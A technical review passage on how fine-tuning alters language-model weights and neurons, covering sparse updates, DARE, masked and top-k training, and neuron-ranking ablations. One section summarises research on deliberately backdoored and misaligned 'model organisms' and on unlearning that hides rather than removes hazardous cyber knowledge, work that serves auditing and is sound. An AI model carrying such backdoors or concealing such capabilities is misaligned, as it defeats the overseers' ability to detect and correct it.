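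Fine-tuning seems to change nearly every weight, though often by too little to alter the stored value. Mukherjee and colleagues' result still holds for the models people download and run, but their figures for unchanged weights may be somewhat too high. Their tolerance of 0.00001 is larger than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values for weights below about 0.002, so it can miss real changes. Zhu and colleagues used a stricter test, equivalent to checking whether the stored values were identical. They found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from models trained for unusually long, one of them for over 3,000 steps. Most of the models were not in the earlier study, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two studies is due to the tolerance.

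### Why reinforcement learning changes less

The two kinds of training still differ under the stricter count. Zhu and colleagues compared two models that started from the same Qwen3-14B base and reached similar results in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning left 18.8 per cent of the stored weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.3 per cent unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues think reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged mainly because of its training data. The model usually learns from text it generated, to which it already assigns high probability, so less needs to change. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left most weights unchanged (91.2 per cent in one case), while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7 per cent unchanged. A penalty for moving away from the original model made almost no difference, with 69.8 per cent of weights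 unchanged with it and 68.8 per cent without it.

Miahi and Belilovsky instead emphasise the learning rate, which is usually lower in reinforcement learning because higher rates make training unstable. In their experiments, training broke down at rates above about 0.000005. Both explanations could be true, and comparing released models cannot separate them because those models may differ in both learning rate and data. Adam adjusts for the size of the gradient, so familiar text would not necessarily lead to smaller steps, but it could still lead to a smaller total change if the steps cancelled out more often.

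Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only amplifies an underlying bias in which weights change. They say that because small steps add up in the 32-bit copy, rounding cannot by itself explain why some weights never move far enough to change their rounded values. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights had a Jaccard similarity of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance, and the changes formed visible stripes along the rows or columns of the matrices.

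However, rounding could explain much of this agreement. A small weight needs only a small change to reach a neighbouring value, so small weights should appear among the changed ones in every run, and Zhu and colleagues did find more of them there than chance would predict. To test their own explanation, they rotated or reordered the weights of some layers without changing what the model computes. The overlap with an unmodified run fell to chance in those layers. But rotating or reordering weights also changes which positions hold small ones, so the overlap should disappear under either explanation. It would be better to compare the 32-bit copies, or to calculate the chance overlap separately for weights of each size.

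### Many directions, a few of them strong

Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted each matrix before training from the same matrix after training and calculated the rank of the difference, the number of independent directions it contains. The average rank was above 99 per cent of the maximum in all four models they list. They conclude that the changed weights, although few, span almost the whole space available to the matrix.

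Altaf points out that random noise also has nearly full rank. By one measure, which counts every direction at least 1 per cent as strong as the strongest, a supervised update to Qwen2.5-0.5B had 97.3 per cent of the maximum number of directions, and noise had 99.6 per cent. So the update looks almost random, but another measure, stable rank, gives a very different result:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

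Here σᵢ is the strength of direction i, and σ₁ is the largest of these strengths. Suppose an update has one direction of strength 10 and 99 of strength 1. The first measure counts all 100 directions, but the stable rank is (10² + 99 × 1²)/10², or about 2. The stable rank of the Qwen update was 0.097 of the maximum, compared with 0.436 for noise. The update's strongest direction had 4.2 per cent of the total squared strength, compared with 0.6 per cent in noise. So the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

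Altaf's control experiments suggest that the strong directions are not a trace of what the model learned. Training on Wikipedia text with the words in scrambled order produced the most concentrated update, with 9.0 per cent of the squared strength in one direction. DPO produced an update of the same shape whether the preferences were real or half of them had been swapped at random.

### Keeping only some of the changes

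Even if nearly every weight changes, most of the changes may be unnecessary. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to test this, called model grafting. It starts with the pretrained model and gives a chosen set of weights their fine-tuned values:

$$\bar\theta(\gamma)=\gamma\odot\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The mask γ is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest. The aim is to find a very small set of weights that lets the grafted model do the task about as well as the fully fine-tuned one. The paper regards this set as the location of the skill.

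Grafting tests whether a set of weight changes is enough to give the pretrained model a skill, unlike masking, which tests whether the model can do without a set of neurons. The grafted weights only have to supply what the pretrained model lacked, so a successful graft doesn't show that they contain the whole skill. The set also may not be the only one that works, as with the weights that Bayazit and colleagues removed.

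In fact, a random set of changes can be enough. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, wanted to merge several fine-tuned models into one without their changes interfering. Their method, DARE, drops each change δⱼ = θ_ft,ⱼ − θ_pre,ⱼ with probability p and enlarges the changes that remain:

$$\hat\delta_j=\frac{m_j\,\delta_j}{1-p},\qquad m_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

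If each change made by fine-tuning is dropped with probability p = 0.9, about one in ten survives and is scaled up to ten times its original size. Yu and colleagues could drop 90 per cent of the changes in supervised fine-tuned models, and sometimes 99 per cent, without affecting what the models could do.

This can work because the rescaling keeps the average effect the same, and random errors tend to cancel when there are many changes. Suppose n changed weights feed into one number and each change adds the same small amount to it. The typical error after dropping, relative to the full effect, is:

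$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{full effect}}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,n}}$$

For 4,096 weights, the error is about 5 per cent when p = 0.9 and 16 per cent when p = 0.99. If only ten weights produced the effect, the error would be 95 per cent even at p = 0.9. With a single weight and p = 0.9, the effect would vanish nine times out of ten and otherwise be ten times too strong.

Real changes also push in different directions and partly cancel, and the error can then be larger than their combined effect. So it matters that the changes are small. At p = 0.9, the error DARE introduces into the weights is about three times as large as the original update. If the changes are around 0.0002 and the weights around 0.02, the error is about 3 per cent of the size of the weights, which may well do the model little harm. The changes that Yu and colleagues measured were typically within 0.002.

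One of Altaf's results suggests that DARE would fail on some larger updates. A random update as large as the one from post-training (the training that follows pretraining) cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60 to 5 per cent. DARE would introduce an equally large error if it dropped only half the changes. The two errors are not strictly comparable, because DARE's is largest where the original changes were largest, whereas Altaf's noise was spread over the whole matrix. Still, the 90 and 99 per cent figures probably depend on how much training a model has had, rather than being a general limit.

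DARE also affects how to interpret a graft. If a random tenth of the changes is enough after rescaling, then finding a particular tenth that is enough is not evidence of where the skill is. A graft would be informative if it were much smaller than any random set that works, provided the random sets were rescaled in the same way.

Changes too small to alter a weight stored in bfloat16 have no effect on a model that runs in that format. Miahi and Belilovsky use this fact in reinforcement learning, where one set of machines trains the model and another generates text with it. They send only the changed bfloat16 values from the first set to the second, which reduces the data sent by a factor of more than 100 and still gives the second set exactly the same model. They keep the smaller changes because these may combine with later ones to alter the stored value.

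### Changed weights and forgotten skills

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning because it updates fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with both methods on mathematics, chemistry and software tool use. They tried dozens of settings and tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

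But the share of unchanged weights did not consistently predict how much a model forgot. A better predictor was how far its outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96 per cent in a small image-recognition network that the researchers could train many times. When they trained the small network by supervised fine-tuning, with labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model's predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The number of changed weights is thus a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and it does not seem to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

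### Neurons before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, it changes every neuron, but each neuron may still function much as it did before. Suppose each of a neuron's input weights moves by 1 per cent of its size, up or down at random. The cosine similarity between the old and new weight vectors, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, would be about 0.99995, so the neuron would respond to almost the same patterns as before.

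*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared neurons' activation patterns in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 before and after the models were fine-tuned on particular fields. The differences were small overall, although in Llama they rose sharply in the last few layers. The paper concludes that the pretrained neurons remain largely reusable. When the researchers transferred activations between the two versions of a model, corresponding regions also seemed to perform similar functions.

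Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They studied "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault, so that they can check whether a method finds it. There were three kinds:

- Models with a backdoor behave differently when a particular trigger appears in the text.
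- Models with emergent misalignment learned from a narrow set of bad examples and then began to behave badly in unrelated situations.
- Models with subliminal learning picked up a trait from another model's output, even though the text had no apparent connection with it.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in these models with its counterpart in the base model and found that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons had after pretraining. A backdoor, for example, might connect a new trigger to neurons that already promoted the unwanted kind of text. They also used the comparison to identify the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and built auditing methods that can find such behaviour from the weights.

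They made the same comparison for models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model uses its existing neurons. It also means that a model's failure to answer a question is weak evidence that the model has lost the neurons that produced the answer.

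Model organisms are probably an easy case, because their training targets one narrow behaviour, whereas ordinary training for a chat assistant changes many behaviours at once. The amount of training may also matter. Altaf compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 in every pair. In three Qwen models trained for much longer on mathematics or code, the similarity was only 0.20 to 0.60. After changes that large, a neuron may no longer do what it did in the base model.

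## Does it matter whether the top-k or the last-k weights are trained?

If a model needs only some of the changes that fine-tuning makes, it might learn just as well when only the right weights are trained. In *Not Everything is All You Need*, Chen and colleagues tested this by ranking the weights of LLaMA 2 7B and training only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked. They concluded that the model contains "redundant neurons" whose training makes the results worse. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so these results are not about hidden units.

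### How ALLO ranks and trains weights

The study used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss compares the model's probabilities P with those of a frozen copy from before training, P_ref:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)$$

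The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities. At the start the model and its copy give the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the model then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so the model can also reduce it by making both answers less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

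To rank the weights, Chen and colleagues first trained all of them with DPO for one pass through the data. They scored each weight by how far it had moved from its old value θᵢ to its new value θ′ᵢ, divided by the learning rate α:

$$I_i=\frac{\theta'_i-\theta_i}{\alpha}$$

In plain gradient descent, each step changes a weight by α times its gradient, so the score is the sum of the gradients, apart from the sign. A large score means the gradients from the examples consistently moved the weight in the same direction. In a first experiment on two sets of reasoning questions, training only the top 10 per cent of weights reduced the loss faster and gave higher accuracy than training all of them.

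The full method, ALLO, has two stages:

1. In the forgetting stage, the model learns to make rejected answers less likely, using a version of DPO without the preferred answers. The loss counts only the tokens that a second model, trained on GPT-4's corrections, would probably change. Only the top 5 per cent of weights can change, or the top 10 per cent when the task is following instructions.
2. In the learning stage, the model trains with DPO on the top 10 per cent of weights for question answering, 20 per cent for mathematics and 15 per cent for following instructions. The loss ignores some tokens in the rejected answers that the researchers consider noise.

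ALLO had higher averages than ordinary DPO in all three areas, with 64.7 against 63.0 per cent on question answering, 52.6 against 52.0 per cent on mathematics and 65.3 against 61.1 per cent on following instructions. ALLO also adds a forgetting stage and changes which tokens count, so these gains do not show what the mask contributes.

### Top, bottom or all

To isolate the mask, Chen and colleagues varied which weights each stage could change. QASC and OpenBookQA are sets of science questions, MATH has competition problems, and MAWPS has short word problems. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, preferred to those of the starting model:

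| Forgetting stage | Learning stage | QASC | OpenBookQA | MATH | MAWPS | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 55.5 | 52.6 | 11.8 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| top-k | top-k | 62.3 | 59.6 | 13.0 | 82.5 | 55.8 | 74.9 |
| top-k | last-k | 61.8 | 59.0 | 10.2 | 70.9 | 51.7 | 61.2 |
| top-k | all weights | 61.7 | 58.2 | 12.7 | 81.7 | 54.0 | 69.7 |
| last-k | top-k | 62.2 | 59.4 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 55.3 | 70.8 |
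| all weights | top-k | 61.8 | 58.8 | 13.1 | 82.4 | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| left out | top-k | 62.2 | 59.2 | 12.3 | 82.2 | 55.6 | 72.6 |
| top-k | left out | 56.2 | 53.2 | 11.8 | 79.9 | 51.4 | 50.2 |

Chen and colleagues draw attention to OpenBookQA, where even training the last-k weights (59.0 per cent) worked better than training all of them (58.2). They take this as evidence that updates to redundant weights do harm. But the test has only 500 questions, so the difference is 295 right answers against 291. The standard error of each score is about 2.2 percentage points:

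$$\sqrt{\frac{0.59\times0.41}{500}}\approx0.022$$

Comparing the two models on the same questions can be more precise than this suggests, because the same questions tend to be easy or hard for both. But even if the models differed on only those four questions, the result could easily be chance, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Top-k leads last-k by three questions on OpenBookQA and by five out of 926 on QASC.

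The gain over the starting model is much more informative. Training the last-k weights raised OpenBookQA accuracy from 52.6 to 59.0 per cent, nearly as much as training the top-k weights did. If the lowest-ranked weights were irrelevant to this task, training them alone should have raised accuracy very little.

The choice did matter for mathematics. The model with last-k training solved about 240 fewer of the 2,065 MAWPS problems than the one with top-k training, a gap of about nine standard errors. It also solved 140 fewer of the 5,000 MATH problems. That gap and the 13.7-point gap on Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, are both well beyond chance, but the four-point gap on AlpacaEval could be chance.

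These calculations only account for luck in the choice of test questions. The two maths scores come from the same trained model, so one bad training run would lower both. The study gives one score per setting and no measure of how much scores vary between runs.

Last-k training improved the model on Arena-Hard, but less than top-k training did. On MAWPS, it lowered the model's score from 79.9 to 70.9 per cent, so it must have damaged an ability the model already had.

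The evidence that top-k training beats training every weight is much weaker. Top-k training leads by 0.3 points on MATH and 0.8 on MAWPS, both well within chance, and by 5.2 points on Arena-Hard, which is less than two standard errors. The ablation therefore shows that the lowest-ranked weights were a poor choice to train for two of the three areas, but not that training redundant weights along with the others does harm.

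Training the top-k rather than the last-k weights made little difference in the forgetting stage. The largest gap between them was 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, about one and a half standard errors. The stage itself has little effect, since a model trained with only the forgetting stage scored about the same as the starting model on most tests.

### Which weights are "last"?

The ranking is ambiguous because the score can be negative. Suppose four weights score +3, +1, 0 and −4. If the ranking uses the size of the score, the weight that moved by −4 comes first and the one that did not move comes last. If it uses the signed score, the weight at +3 comes first and the one at −4 comes last, even though it moved furthest. Chen and colleagues describe the top weights as the "most updated", which suggests that they ranked by size, but their formula contains no absolute value. If they did rank by the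 signed score, last-k training would use weights that the task had changed a lot, and its success on science questions would be unsurprising.

The score also depends on the optimiser. Because Adam adjusts for gradient size, the score would mostly measure how consistently, rather than how strongly, the data pushed a weight in one direction.

Rounding could make the bottom of the ranking arbitrary. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO can leave most of a model's stored weights exactly as they were. If half the weights score exactly zero, a ranking by size cannot determine which of them belong to the last tenth.

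### Random weights work too

Chen and colleagues did not train a random set of weights, so their results cannot show whether the top-k weights are unusually good or the last-k weights unusually bad. Xu and Zhang (2024) tested random sets in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*. They used supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 examples per task and trained randomly chosen weights in two of the matrices that each attention layer uses. With OPT-13B, training the whole model gave an average score of 75.8 on eleven tasks. Training random weights equal to 0.01 per cent of the model's total gave 76.1, and 0.001 per cent gave 75.2.

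These results depended on a much higher learning rate. The table gives the best rate and the accuracy for Llama 2 7B on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another:

| Weights trained | Sentiment: learning rate | Accuracy (%) | Inference: learning rate | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.000001 | 94.7 | 0.00001 | 85.9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 95.4 | 0.0001 | 85.4 |
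| 0.1% | 0.001 | 95.5 | 0.001 | 85.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 95.5 | 0.01 | 85.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.05 | 95.5 | 0.05 | 83.0 |

On the sentiment task, the best learning rate was almost inversely proportional to the share of weights trained, because when fewer weights are trained, each has to move further. If a model could learn a task by moving a million weights by 0.0001 each, then training only 1 per cent of them would require each to move by about 0.01 for the same effect. At the old learning rate, this would take a hundred times as many steps. When Xu and Zhang trained sparse masks at low rates for longer, accuracy kept rising, which confirmed that the masks had been undertrained.

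A rate of 0.05 would normally make training diverge, but a mask also makes the loss less sensitive to each step. In gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate depends on λ_max, the loss's curvature in its steepest direction. When many weights contribute to that direction, training only a share p of them reduces the curvature roughly in proportion:

$$\eta_{\max}=\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}},\qquad \lambda_{\max}\propto p$$

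Xu and Zhang derived a version of this for linear regression and measured lower curvature under sparser masks in their language models.

This matters for ALLO because Chen and colleagues list only one learning rate per task and stage, with none specific to the ablations. If the last-k weights influence the loss less, they would have to change more, and the same rate would leave them undertrained. That could explain the smaller gain on Arena-Hard, but not the fall on MAWPS, because an undertrained model should stay near its starting point. The shared rate could also distort the comparison with training all the weights, because a rate that suits a tenth of them may be about ten times too high for the whole model.

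Random masks do not always match full training. When Xu and Zhang trained OPT-1.3B on all 27,300 examples of a reading task, the model scored 81.2 per cent with all its weights trained, 80.1 per cent with a random 0.1 per cent trained, and only 72.2 per cent with a random 0.001 per cent trained. A small set of weights may not have enough freedom to learn everything in a larger training set.

### Twenty masks with almost nothing in common

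*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) extended the experiment to reinforcement learning. Its title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can be trained to match the whole. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, harder mathematics and a name-sorting task. For each test they drew 20 random masks, each selecting 1 per cent of the weights to train, and nearly all of the resulting models matched or beat fully trained ones.

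Two such masks have very few weights in common. If each includes a share p of the weights at random, their expected Jaccard similarity is:

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}\approx0.005\quad\text{for }p=0.01$$

Performance stayed close to that of full training when as few as about 0.05 per cent of the weights were trained, but dropped sharply at 0.01 per cent. When 1 per cent of the weights were trained, weights chosen at random from the whole model gave better results than weights from only the first or last layer. Training broke down more often with masks than without them. The researchers did not test whether the models forgot anything.

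Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that many masks work because each step of this training needs to change the model's behaviour in only a few independent ways. They estimate that in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, about 44 directions account for nearly all the variation in the gradients on the sorting task. Finding weight changes with the right effect in all 44 directions is like solving 44 equations, which usually have a solution if there are more than 44 trainable weights to serve as unknowns. This works only if every direction depends a little on many weights, so that a random selection includes some that influence it.

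The argument explains why different masks can do the same job, but not how large a mask has to be. Training already deteriorated with 49,000 weights, about a thousand times as many as 44. With only 44, any solution may require some weights to change by very large amounts, and the equations would then no longer hold because they assume small changes.

### Largest or smallest

*NeuroAda* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fair comparison between the top and the bottom of a ranking. It defines each row of a matrix as a neuron and trains a fixed number of weights in every row. The method leaves the original weights frozen and gives each selected weight a trainable offset, which starts at zero and can be added into the weight after training. This saves memory, because training with an ordinary mask usually involves computing gradients for all the weights and then discarding most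 of those gradients.

One experiment on LLaMA-7B compared four selections of weights to train: the largest in each row, the smallest, those with the largest gradients, and random ones. The learning rate was tuned separately for each selection. Averaged over several budgets, all four scored between 77.7 and 79.2 per cent on commonsense questions and between 35.9 and 36.5 per cent on GSM8K. The largest weights scored highest most often, but only by a small margin.

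This comparison does not contradict the fall on MAWPS, because Zhang and colleagues did not train the weights with the smallest gradients, the nearest equivalent to Chen and colleagues' last-k. They also trained the same number of weights in every row, whereas Chen and colleagues ranked all the model's weights together, so their last-k weights could be concentrated in a few matrices. Concentration seems to matter, since NeuroAda worked better when it trained weights in more rows, and when Xu and Zhang trained whole columns instead of scattered weights, accuracy was lower and fell faster as the budget shrank.

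The training method can matter more than the choice of weights. NeuroAda outscored ordinary masked training by about 9 points on commonsense questions when each trained 6 per cent of the weights, and by about 14 points at 10 per cent. Masked training changes the weights themselves, while NeuroAda changes numbers added to them, which in principle is equivalent. One possible reason for the gap is numerical precision, because a bfloat16 number that starts at zero can record much smaller changes than a bfloat16 weight of ordinary size.

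### Training only the keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues tried a much smaller selection, the rows and columns that they call keystone neurons, whose removal makes a model useless. They trained two Llama models on 10,000 worked maths solutions, once with all the weights free to change and once with only those of the keystone neurons. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | Weights trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU |
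|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 83.4 | 49.6 | 70.9 |
| | all | 70.1 | 31.4 | 62.5 |
| | keystone only | 84.3 | 51.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | none | 29.3 | 23.6 | 41.1 |
| | all | 45.0 | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| | keystone only | 50.3 | 29.8 | 44.8 |

For the 8B model, keystone-only training looks good mainly because full training did so badly. Both used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for full training. After keystone-only training, the model solved 12 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and eight more of the 500 MATH-500 problems than it did before, but these gains could be due to chance.

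The 1B model's gain of 21 points on GSM8K is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect better mathematics. Answers counted only if they were inside a particular box command, which all the training solutions used, so the model may partly have learned to format its answers correctly. Ji and colleagues did not train a random set of rows and columns, and a random set might have done just as well.

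Their measurements of weight changes raise another doubt. Under keystone-only training of the 8B model, the keystone weights changed by 0.00000005 on average, compared with 0.00027 under full training. At this learning rate, the optimiser typically moves a weight by about 0.00002 per step, and training lasted about 600 steps. The average may be so small because it includes many frozen weights from the same matrices. If it does not, the keystone weights hardly changed, and it is hard to see how the smaller model could have learned so much through them.

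### Removing weights after training

Mask fine-tuning permanently removes weights from a model after ordinary training. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of fully fine-tuned models and learned which 10 per cent to remove from a group of four neighbouring layers. Bayazit and colleagues used a similar technique to erase facts, but Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained the mask on the same examples used for fine-tuning.

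The learned masks improved the scores of all four models on all six tests, while further ordinary fine-tuning mostly lowered them. The table shows two of the results, in per cent:

| Weights removed | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.8 | 59.6 |
| random | 38.4 | 58.8 |
| smallest | 42.6 | 59.8 |
| learned selection | 47.3 | 65.6 |

Here the selection clearly matters, because a removed weight contributes nothing, unlike a frozen one.

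Zhang and colleagues describe their method as removing irrelevant or even harmful weights, but learning a mask is also a form of training, because it chooses among an enormous number of combinations to fit the examples. The removal can therefore teach the model something new even if none of the removed weights was harmful on its own. The researchers also chose the layers separately for each model and subject by trying several groups and keeping the best-scoring one. If they used the same tests for the final results, the gains would look somewhat larger than they are.

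### Why a successful training mask does not locate a skill

Suppose a model gives the right answer once the sum of 1,000 particular weights rises by 1. Training could raise all of them by 0.001, or any ten of them by 0.1. Since training any ten would produce the right answer, a researcher who trained only one set of ten might wrongly conclude that the skill is stored there. The other 990 weights would still contribute as much as they did before training.

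The 20 random masks show that something like this happens in real models. If a successful mask revealed where a skill was stored, the same skill would have to be stored in 20 almost entirely different places. Similarly, in Pan and colleagues' experiments with editing facts, random neurons could often learn a new answer nearly as well as the selected ones.

A failed mask does not show where the skill is stored either. The fall on MAWPS means that changing the last-k weights, in that run and at that learning rate, disrupted the model's arithmetic, but not that the arithmetic was in the top-k weights. The last-k weights may even have been useful for mathematics before training changed them.

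A better test of ALLO's ranking would be to train the top 10 per cent of weights, the bottom 10 per cent and several random sets separately, with the same number of weights from each matrix and a suitable learning rate for each set. If training the top-k weights still gave the best results over repeated runs, this would show that the ranking picks out weights that are especially effective to train for the task. Testing whether the model already relied on those weights would require switching them off before any training.

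## When neurons are switched off by rank, does the ranking hold up?

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on its top-ranked units is to switch them off, which Chen and colleagues did not do when they trained the top and bottom weights with ALLO. If a ranking is right, masking the lowest-ranked units should do little harm, and masking the same number of the highest-ranked ones should do a lot. However, a ranking can fail this test even if every score in it is correct.

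### Correct scores, wrong masks

Take the network with the output min(1, a + b), in which two neurons back each other up, and add a third neuron, c. All three activations are 1:

$$y=\min(1,\,a+b)+0.1\,c$$

The output is 1.1. Removing a or b alone changes nothing, while removing c lowers the output to 1.0. Tested one at a time, the neurons therefore score 0, 0 and 0.1, and c comes first in the ranking. Masks built from that ranking have these effects:

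| Mask | Neurons switched off | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| top-1 | c | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| last-1 | a or b | 1.1 | 0 |
| top-2 | c, and a or b | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| last-2 | a and b | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The ranking fails badly when two neurons are switched off together, although it holds up when only one is. Switching off the two neurons ranked least important destroys almost the whole output and does ten times as much damage as switching off the top-ranked neuron.

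A scoring method that scales all the neurons together, as integrated gradients can, gives a and b 0.5 each and c 0.1. That ranking passes when two neurons are masked but fails when one is, because removing a alone causes no drop and removing c causes a drop of 0.1. No order of these three neurons can pass at both sizes, because the most damaging single neuron to remove is c and the most damaging pair is a and b. When a ranking fails the test in a real model, the scores may be poor, or there may be no ranking of that model's neurons that would pass.

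### Top and bottom in translation models

An early use of the test was on translation systems built from LSTMs, a kind of network that transformers have largely replaced. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) used "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the network's hidden state. They trained three models on different data and assumed that important neurons would have counterparts in the other models, so they scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which compares a system's translations with human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5 per cent) to zero lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by 0.5.

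That is a clear pass for this ranking, at least for small masks. Their second ranking had a more complicated result. They trained a classifier to name each word's part of speech from the hidden state, and ranked the neurons by the weight the classifier gave them. They then kept only the top or bottom tenth, first with the original classifier and then with one retrained on those neurons alone. For English, the accuracies were as follows:

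| Neurons kept | Original classifier (%) | Retrained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |

With the original classifier, the bottom tenth of neurons seem to contain almost no information. Retraining the classifier reveals that they contain a lot of information the original did not use. It is hard to say how much of this concerns grammar, because always choosing a word's most common part of speech is right 91.6 per cent of the time, so a classifier could reach 80.6 per cent accuracy just by recognising many of the words.

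### The ranking and the classifier that tests it

In both columns, the result depends on the classifier as well as on the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT and treated the 768 coordinates of a layer's output as neurons. They compared three rankings:

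- The first used the weights of a linear classifier, as Dalvi and colleagues had done.
- The second added neurons one by one, each time choosing the one that most helped a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations.
- The third used no classifier and ranked neurons by how much their average value differed between, say, singular and plural words.

They tested every ranking, its reverse and a random order with both classifiers on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In almost half of these, the top-ranked neurons always did better than random ones, and random ones did better than the bottom-ranked. In the rest, one classifier could do better with random or bottom-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked ones. The second classifier was good at memorising which word had which label, and it failed where activations did not follow a bell curve. Neither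 trait reflects the quality of a ranking, so a researcher who tests each ranking only with its own classifier may end up comparing the classifiers rather than the rankings.

The other pitfall is to assume that a model uses whatever information a classifier can find in it. When Antverg and Belinkov set neurons to zero in the running model, they could remove about 400 of the 768 in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing its error rate. In some cases, masking from the bottom of a ranking worked better than masking from the top. They then tried shifting the activations instead:

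$$h_i\;\leftarrow\;h_i+\alpha_i\big(q_i(z')-q_i(z)\big)$$

Here qᵢ(z) is the neuron's average value for words with label z, such as feminine, and z′ is the opposite label. The factor αᵢ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons made the model predict a wrong word in 49 per cent of cases, and in 37 per cent of cases the prediction was the right word in the wrong gender. Setting 50 neurons from the same ranking to zero produced errors in 1 per cent of cases, and none of these errors was the right word in the wrong gender.

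If zeroing the top-ranked neurons has no effect, that is weak evidence against the ranking. Zeroing removes some of the signs that a word is feminine, but other neurons still supply the rest. Shifting the top-ranked neurons' values, by contrast, adds signs that the word is masculine.

The shift test favours the third ranking, though, which Antverg and Belinkov conclude is best at finding neurons the model uses. That ranking puts neurons with the largest difference in averages first, and the same difference determines how far each neuron is shifted. Its top neurons therefore get larger shifts than those of the other rankings. Repeating the test with shifts of equal total size would show how much of its advantage remains.

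### Seven rankings in five models

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) applied the masking test to current models on a much larger scale. They tested five models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They switched off rows of the attention and feed-forward matrices; Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows. Masking either the gate row or the up row of a hidden unit switches the unit off, so masking a random 30 per cent of rows switches off about 51 per cent of hidden units (1 − 0.7²). Percentages of rows are therefore not comparable with percentages of neurons.

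The researchers ranked all of a model's rows together, using seven scores:

- **Random:** a random number.
- **Magnitude:** the average size of the row's weights.
- **Mean activation:** the average size of the number the row produces.
- **Row-summed Wanda:** the size of each weight times the typical size of its input, added up over the row.
- **Integrated gradients:** the path method used for knowledge neurons, with 16 steps.
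- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):** a division of the output among the rows that produced it.
- **Consensus:** the average of a row's positions in the last two rankings.

LRP works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. If unit i contributes zᵢⱼ to unit j, and unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule is:

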